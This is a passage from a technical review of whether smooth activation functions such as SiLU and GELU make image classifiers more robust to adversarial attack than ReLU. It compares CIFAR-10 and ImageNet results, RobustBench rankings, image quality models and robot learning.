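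Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the same approach to study how robustness depends on network size and the amount and quality of data. They trained 233 combinations of network and dataset, all with SiLU, and searched for the best learning rate and batch size at each dataset size. Their best network, a WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% robust accuracy. The recipe began with ReLU networks but has now been tuned on SiLU networks, so swapping in ReLU without retuning would be unfair to ReLU.

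Of these later teams, only Peng et al. are known to have tested ReLU, and they found that SiLU did better on ImageNet. Parametric SiLU and PSSiLU did worse there than plain SiLU, so Peng et al. replaced every ReLU with plain SiLU. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 71.07%, 0.4 points above the network of Wang and colleagues. Both networks use SiLU, so the lead must come from other parts of the design.

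*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) also uses SiLU, testing an image preprocessing method on Wide ResNets trained with TRADES and diffusion-generated images.

### What the leaderboard can show

In April 2026, the networks of these teams dominated the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench:

| Rank | Entry | Robust accuracy |
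|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% |
| 2 | The first-placed network with an added operator | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng et al., modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 6 | A WRN-70-16 combined with a ResNet-152 | 69.71% |
| 7 | The fourth-placed network with an added operator | 68.94% |
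| 8 | A WRN-70-16 combined with a ResNet-152 | 68.06% |

The eight entries overlap, so they represent fewer than eight independent choices of SiLU. The second and seventh modify finished networks from the same list, and the sixth and eighth rely on a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images, the same network size and amount of data that Wang and colleagues used. The four original designs all build on the DeepMind recipe, and DeepMind's researchers had measured a lead of about one point for SiLU on a smaller network. Later teams had little reason to revisit the choice, because they were studying something else and wanted results comparable with the previous record.

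SiLU does not explain the progress since 2020 either. The DeepMind network and the current leader both use it, yet the leader's robust accuracy is almost eight points higher. The gain came from more and better generated images, longer training and larger networks.

The 14th-ranked network, by Huang and colleagues, probably also uses ReLU. The leaderboard rarely lists activation functions, but their recommended block uses ReLU. The network scores 65.79%, almost level with the DeepMind network's 65.87%, and both were trained on extra photographs. This shows that a team can get close to the 2020 record without SiLU, but not that ReLU and SiLU are equally good, because Huang and colleagues also rearranged the layers.

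SiLU doesn't lead in every recent comparison on CIFAR-10 either. GELU came first, with 51.7%, among the standard functions that Yu and colleagues tested on a ResNet-18 in 2026.

### Why SiLU trailed ReLU with generated images

The strongest evidence against a lasting advantage comes from Dai and colleagues, whose SiLU network finished 4.2 points behind ReLU when they trained a WRN-28-10 with six million generated images. Other results make it unlikely that SiLU becomes a handicap once data is plentiful. According to RobustBench, Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-28-10 with SiLU reached 60.7% using one million images from the same type of generator, 5.6 points more than Dai and colleagues got from SiLU and 1.5 more than they got from ReLU. Dai and colleagues' SiLU network therefore fell well short of what SiLU can do with such images. ReLU might also have improved under Rebuffi and colleagues' training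 recipe.

The experiment that Dai and colleagues ran with TinyImages is easier to compare with the DeepMind study. Both teams trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 photographs, using PGD-10 and ordinary adversarial training. Yet the functions compare very differently with ReLU:

| Function | Lead over ReLU, Gowal and colleagues | Lead over ReLU, Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | +1.1 | −0.7 |
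| ELU | −1.9 | −4.8 |
| Softplus | −0.6 | −10.3 |

Neither the amount of data nor the loss can explain these differences. Several other settings differ, and Wang and colleagues' recipe differs from the other two.

| Setting | Gowal and colleagues' activation study | Dai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | ordinary adversarial training | ordinary adversarial training | TRADES |
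| Weight averaging | no | none listed | yes |
| Learning-rate schedule | two sudden cuts | cosine | cosine |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | not listed | 0.0005 |
| Epochs with extra data | 400 | 200 | 400 to 2,400 |
| Images used to choose the checkpoint | held-out | test | held-out |

The schedule probably explains part of the reversal. When Gowal and colleagues switched their ReLU network to a cosine schedule, it lost 3.3 points without extra photographs but only 0.5 with them. A cosine schedule could therefore have put ReLU behind when Dai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and let it catch up when they added data. The schedule doesn't explain why SiLU did so badly with the generated images, since Wang and colleagues combined SiLU with a cosine schedule and got good results.

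Shorter training is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues found that their SiLU network was still underfitted after 400 epochs when trained on 20 million images, and Dai and colleagues stopped at 200. But Gowal and colleagues' ReLU network lost only about one point when they cut its training from 400 epochs to 200, so this explanation would require shorter training to hurt SiLU much more than ReLU.

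Weight decay on batch normalization would fit the pattern better, because it can flatten functions with a gentle bend but not ReLU. This would explain why softplus did badly and why parametric softplus, which can sharpen its own bend, did better. With the TinyImages photographs, parametric softplus scored 55.1%, compared with 45.2% for ordinary softplus and 55.5% for ReLU. The explanation is a conjecture, because neither team describes how it treated batch normalization. The softplus comparison is also uncertain, since Gowal and colleagues don't specify a sharpness factor and may have used a sharper version.

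SiLU also trailed ReLU when Dai and colleagues used TRADES with generated images. However, they list a penalty weight of 0.6, while Wang and colleagues used 5 and found that values below 4 reduced robustness. If the listed value is right, the experiment is weak evidence of how SiLU performs under the modern recipe.

### A comparison that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would start from the recipe of Wang and colleagues and train ReLU, SiLU and GELU versions of the WRN-28-10. All three should use the same generated images, loss, training attack, weight averaging and number of epochs. Researchers should tune weight decay and learning rate equally thoroughly for each function, both with and without weight decay on batch normalization. They should choose settings and checkpoints on held-out images and run AutoAttack on the test images only at the end.

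Repeated runs would reveal small differences between activation functions. Wang and colleagues trained one SiLU network five times and got 63.35% with a spread of ±0.12 points. If ReLU varies as little, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.08 points, small enough to detect a lead of 0.3 points.

Repeating the comparison with zero, one million and 20 million generated images, and with short and long training, would help explain SiLU's lead. If the lead shrinks as robust overfitting disappears, that would support the view that SiLU acts as a regularizer. If it holds steady or grows, better optimization or a better-suited shape becomes a more likely explanation.

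A larger study could use the scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. For generated images as good as real ones, they model the loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Fitting the formula separately to ReLU and SiLU networks would show where they differ. An advantage in the data term, B/D^β, would fade as the dataset grows, and one in the size term, A/N^α, would fade as the network grows. Only a lower value of E would mean that SiLU keeps its advantage however large the network and dataset become.

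## Whether the advantage holds on ImageNet and in other tasks

On CIFAR-10, SiLU's best-supported lead over ReLU is about one point. The nine-point gain that started the debate was measured on ImageNet, with one ResNet-50 and one training recipe. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger networks. Other researchers have since tried different recipes, newer network designs and tasks other than classifying photographs.

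### ReLU and SiLU at five network sizes

Xie and colleagues enlarged ResNet-50 in three ways. They made it three times deeper (ResNet-152), made its layers four times wider (ResNeXt-50-32x8d, a ResNet variant that splits its convolutions into parallel groups), and raised the image resolution from 224 to 380 pixels per side. They then combined all three in one network. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 for each activation function.

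| Network | ReLU | SiLU | SiLU's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 at resolution 380 | 36.9% | 44.1% | 7.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d at resolution 380 | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |

The SiLU network is more robust than the ReLU network in every pair. An ordinary ResNet-50 with SiLU is also more robust than each of the three ReLU networks that Xie and colleagues enlarged in only one way. Changing the activation function therefore improved robustness more than tripling the depth did, and it required far less computation.

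However, the lead shrinks steadily as the ReLU network improves, roughly halving between the first row and the last. Combining all three changes added 13.3 points with ReLU but only 8.9 with SiLU. SiLU also removed a smaller share of the ReLU network's errors on the largest network (9%) than on ResNet-50 (14%), so the lead doesn't shrink only because there are fewer errors left to fix. On CIFAR-10, Pang et al. and Singla et al. also found that smooth functions helped small networks most. On ImageNet, the benefit is still substantial at the largest size in the table, but nine points is too much to expect for a large network.

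The five pairs also share a training recipe of PGD-1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and 100 epochs, so they are not independent confirmations. If single-step training or low weight decay hurts ReLU, it does so in all five. ReLU lost 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 with low weight decay. Overfitting may matter less on ImageNet, which has far more images, but it still occurs. When Xie and colleagues trained their ReLU ResNet-50 for 200 epochs instead of 100, it gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.8 points of robust accuracy. They did not report tuning the weight decay for either function or for the larger networks.

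### The EfficientNet-L1 record

In the 2020 paper, Xie and colleagues also used SiLU in EfficientNets, a family of networks that came from an automated search over designs. Robust accuracy rose with network size, from 37.6% for the smallest, EfficientNet-B0, to 57.0% for B7 and 58.0% for L1. They then changed the recipe for L1 by cutting weight decay to 0.00001, doubling training to 200 epochs, and adding early stopping, weight averaging, stronger data augmentation and two methods that randomly switch off parts of the network during training. The final network had a clean accuracy of 82.2% and a robust accuracy of 58.6%, which beat the previous record by 9.5 and 11.6 points.

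That 11.6-point lead comes from comparing two very different networks that both have smooth activation functions, so it does not measure the effect of using a smooth activation function. The previous record holder, Qin and colleagues' ResNet-152, already used softplus, and Xie and colleagues report no EfficientNet-L1 with ReLU.

Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 with SiLU reached 46.0%, one point below the softplus ResNet-152 that held the record. Switching to EfficientNet-L1 while keeping SiLU added 12.0 points, and the new recipe added the last 0.6. By this rough breakdown, the change of network accounts for the whole lead. The one-point deficit means little, since Qin and colleagues used a different training method and tested on only 1,000 images, but it gives no sign that SiLU contributed much to the new record.

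Xie and colleagues also point out that adversarial training reduced EfficientNet-L1's clean accuracy by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50. This is encouraging for large networks, but without a ReLU version, nobody can tell whether SiLU contributed to the smaller drop.

### Other comparisons on ResNet-50

Bai and colleagues compared ReLU with GELU while studying whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Their paper shares an author with the 2020 paper. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), a group with no members in common with the 2020 paper, trained more than 150 ImageNet networks for *RobArch* to find out which design choices improve robustness. The same seven researchers extended the work in *Robust Principles*. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255. The "redesigned" networks have about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but distribute their layers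 differently, shrink the image more gradually and include squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which let a network strengthen or weaken whole channels.

| Comparison | Training | Test attack | ReLU | Smooth function | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, ResNet-50 | PGD-1, 100 epochs | AutoAttack | 26.41% | GELU, 35.51% | 9.10 |
| *Robust Principles*, ResNet-50 | single step, 15 epochs | PGD-10 | 30.59% | GELU, 33.12% | 2.53 |
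| *Robust Principles*, ResNet-50 | single step, 15 epochs | PGD-10 | 30.59% | SiLU, 34.07% | 3.48 |
| *Robust Principles*, redesigned | single step, 15 epochs | PGD-10 | 36.43% | SiLU, 39.65% | 3.22 |
| Peng and colleagues, redesigned | several steps | AutoAttack | 41.44% | SiLU and one normalization layer fewer per block, 44.14% | 2.70 |

The fourth row is the most reliable. For this comparison, the researchers trained each network three times and evaluated each one three times, and the standard deviations were 0.17 and 0.27 points. The 3.2-point lead is far larger than either. It is also close to the lead on the unmodified ResNet-50, so SiLU still helped after other changes had already made the network more robust.

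The two networks in the fifth row differ in more than their activation function, because the second also lacks the first batch normalization layer in each block. Under the 15-epoch recipe, removing that layer from the SiLU network added only 0.4 points, so most of the 2.7 points probably came from SiLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function and found that SiLU led by 1.8 points after PGD-3 training.

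The smooth function leads in all these comparisons, but only Bai and colleagues report a lead of nearly nine points. Their ReLU baseline looks weak, because Peng and colleagues list a ReLU ResNet-50, trained with several attack steps, that reached 34.96% under AutoAttack. That is 8.6 points above the ReLU network of Bai and colleagues and only half a point below their GELU network. However, the stronger ReLU network had a lower clean accuracy, 63.9% against 66.8% for the weaker ReLU network and 67.4% for the GELU network, and training with more attack steps takes longer. GELU's advantage under the faster recipe of Bai and colleagues is therefore real, but much of the nine-point gap in robust accuracy seems to reflect how badly that recipe suits ReLU.

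The number of attack steps may not be the main reason, because a second step helped Xie and colleagues' ReLU network only a little. The recipes also differ in other ways. Training length could matter, since the lead with single-step training was nine points after 100 epochs and about three after 15. A ReLU network has less time to overfit in 15 epochs.

### What else the ResNet experiments show

Peng and colleagues claim in both papers that functions with a learnable shape do worse on ImageNet, but this is less clear from the results at other perturbation sizes. They trained with perturbations of up to 5/255 and tested at three sizes.

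| Function | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.05% | 42.81% | 30.59% | 12.62% |
| GELU | 57.48% | 45.05% | 33.12% | 14.80% |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 46.21% | 34.07% | 14.68% |
| Parametric SiLU | 56.38% | 44.90% | 33.76% | 15.40% |
| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 44.44% | 32.22% | 13.71% |

Parametric SiLU is slightly behind plain SiLU at 4/255 and slightly ahead at 8/255. Peng and colleagues concluded that learnable functions are not compatible with large datasets, but these differences are too small to support that. The evidence does support their advice to use plain SiLU, because it is simpler and has the highest clean accuracy.

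Another result counts against the view that every kink damages the gradients. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks contain their own activation function, and Peng and colleagues at first left it as ReLU while using SiLU everywhere else in the redesigned network. Switching the blocks to SiLU as well lowered robust accuracy from 39.5% to 38.2%, although the same change had raised it by one point in a network that used ReLU elsewhere. If smoother gradients were all that mattered, removing the last ReLUs should not have hurt. A single run could produce a misleading difference of this size, but the researchers took it seriously enough to keep ReLU in the blocks.

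ResNet-50 also has one max-pooling layer, which introduces kinks. Xie and colleagues left it in place because modern networks rarely use such layers. Peng and colleagues removed it and moved the downsampling to a later layer, which raised robust accuracy under the 15-epoch recipe by 2.65 points, slightly less than the gain from SiLU. They attribute the improvement to more gradual downsampling, which lets the network process the image at a higher resolution through more layers. Smoother gradients may also have contributed, but nobody has separated the two effects. Replacing max-pooling with a smooth average over the same region, while keeping the resolution unchanged, could separate them.

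### Vision transformers and ConvNeXt

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them with attention, which combines information across patches. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several features taken from vision transformers. Both use GELU by default, while an ordinary ResNet uses ReLU, so comparing a transformer with a ResNet also compares the two activation functions.

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Under PGD-100, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 40.3%, eight points more than ResNet-50 with ReLU. Switching the ResNet to GELU closed the gap, and AutoAttack then gave 35.51% for the ResNet and 35.50% for the transformer. The activation function was enough to explain the difference in this comparison, although earlier researchers had credited transformers with greater robustness to attack.

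However, GELU did not make the transformer robust under every training recipe. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe, its accuracy under PGD-100 was 31.9%, about the same as that of the ReLU ResNet-50. The usual transformer recipe initially gave only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5, because heavy data augmentation made the adversarial images too hard to learn. Phasing in the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. With Peng and colleagues' 15-epoch recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached only 10.5% under PGD-10 and Swin-T, another transformer, reached 18.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-50 with ReLU.

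Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made the most detailed study of recipes for these newer networks in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained with two steps of APGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, and tested with AutoAttack at 4/255. The table shows how robust accuracy changed as they added each improvement.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights, basic augmentation | 37.1% | 31.8% |
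| Starting from a normally trained network | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| Adding heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| Training for 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% |

The recipe added about 12 points to each network without any change to the activation function, more than SiLU added to ResNet-50 in the 2020 experiment. Singh and colleagues also used a few convolutions in place of the layer that first cuts the image into patches, which raised the final figures to 49.5% and 48.1%. The new layers use GELU, like the rest of the network, but the main experiments never compare it with ReLU, so they don't show how much of ConvNeXt's robustness comes from GELU.

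Singh and colleagues varied weight decay around their default value on ImageNet and saw no effect on robustness, whereas it had mattered in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Their networks start from weights trained without adversarial examples and differ from ResNets in many other ways, so the result may not hold for ReLU networks on ImageNet.

ConvNeXts and vision transformers already use GELU instead of ReLU, so anyone training one mainly has to choose between GELU and other smooth functions. On ResNet-50, SiLU beat GELU by about one point in *Robust Principles* and by 0.8 points in the PGD-3 experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Neither comparison used a ConvNeXt or a transformer. The effect could be smaller in ConvNeXt, which has one activation layer per block, while ResNet-50 has three.

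Changing the activation function also takes more compute when adversarial training starts from a normally trained network. Public ConvNeXt weights were trained with GELU, and most public ResNet weights with ReLU. A new activation function changes the output of every layer, so normal training would probably have to be repeated, at least in part. Singh and colleagues faced a similar problem with their new first layers and ran 100 epochs of normal training before adversarial training. Starting from normally trained weights added 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-T and 7.3 for ViT-S, so a small gain from SiLU would not justify giving up that benefit.

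Newer studies have done little to isolate the effect on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench as of February 2025. At least seven were ConvNeXt or Swin networks, which use GELU, or were built on one. This confirms that networks with GELU do well, but like the CIFAR-10 ranking, the ImageNet ranking doesn't separate the effect of the activation function from the effects of network design, size and training.

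Yu and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in 2026, and the ResNet-50 results give little reason to expect their preferred curvature of 4 to 10 to suit ImageNet as well. Softplus with a curvature of 2.5 did worse than SiLU with 0.5 in the 2020 experiment, and parametric SiLU, which could have learned a higher curvature, did not clearly beat plain SiLU. If the 4 to 10 range did suit ImageNet, the default GELU's curvature of about 0.8 would be far too low, and changing the activation could bring a large gain. A sweep over curvature on ConvNeXt would answer the question directly.

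Some researchers still prefer ReLU after testing alternatives on smaller problems. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* found that ReLU gave the best compromise between clean and robust accuracy, and therefore used it for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared network without pooling their data.

### Image quality assessment

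An image quality model gives a picture a score that should match human judgement. Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, studied models that score an image without seeing an undistorted original. An attacker might want to inflate the score, for example to win a benchmark for image enhancement. If f is the model, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

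max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(x + δ) − f(x)

This task has no class boundary, so any rise in the score counts as damage. The defender also can't simply make the model insensitive to small changes, because the model has to respond to small differences in quality.

Meleshin and colleagues mainly proposed a different defence, based on layers that preserve the size of a signal, but they also tested smooth activation functions in image quality models. Replacing every ReLU consistently made the models slightly more robust, but in some cases their scores then agreed less well with human ratings. Replacing ReLU only in layers without pretrained weights avoided this problem, but it had little effect because image quality models usually add just a few new layers to a pretrained network.

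Meleshin and colleagues found smooth functions more useful alongside defences that change the training, although only in some cases. They considered two such defences, adversarial training and a penalty on large input gradients. In the ImageNet experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, a gradient penalty worked far better with GELU or SiLU than with ReLU. The same effect may have helped in Meleshin and colleagues' study, but they don't report in the main text which combinations worked.

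A smooth function gave little protection by itself, and Bai and colleagues found the same on ImageNet when they attacked networks without adversarial training. At a perturbation limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step, DeiT-S with GELU kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 with ReLU kept 17.8%. At a limit of 4/255, both fell to zero. These results don't contradict Xie and colleagues, whose claim was about adversarial training.

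### Robot learning

Earlier work had found that adversarial training made robots perform worse overall. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues asked whether recent advances had made it practical for robots. They tested smooth activation functions in two tasks, citing the low-curvature argument of Singla and colleagues.

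In the first task, a small convolutional network steered a simulated car using camera images. The researchers trained it with multi-step attacks at limits from 0 to 8 colour steps, then counted how often the car left the road in 400 drives per network. Networks with SiLU did worse than the baseline. However, the drives included no attacks, so they measured only how much adversarial training harmed ordinary driving, and SiLU could still have improved robustness. At the larger training limits, no network drove safely, whichever activation function it used, while most networks without adversarial training completed all 200 drives in familiar conditions without a crash.

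The second task involved a robot that navigates with a laser scanner. Here the training method guarantees that the robot will never choose to move forward when the scanner detects an obstacle. Stricter safety levels count more readings as obstacles, and level 0 is ordinary training with no guarantee. Lechner and colleagues used ELU because the method does not work with SiLU, which falls and then rises. The table gives validation accuracy, averaged over five runs, for networks with 1.4 million parameters.

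| Safety level | Baseline | ELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 53.8% |

ELU was already 12 points behind in ordinary training, so part of its deficit is unrelated to safety or robustness. The gap doubled at levels 1 and 2, possibly because of how such guarantees work. The method tracks the range of values that each unit can take over all the inputs the guarantee covers. If that range is −1 to −0.5, ReLU turns it into exactly zero, whereas ELU passes on a range from about −0.63 to −0.39. This widens the ranges in later layers and makes the guarantee harder to satisfy without losing accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't track ranges, so it would not have this problem. Lechner and colleagues, who trained the ELU networks with the same learning rate as the baseline, suggest that training with guarantees may need different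 settings.
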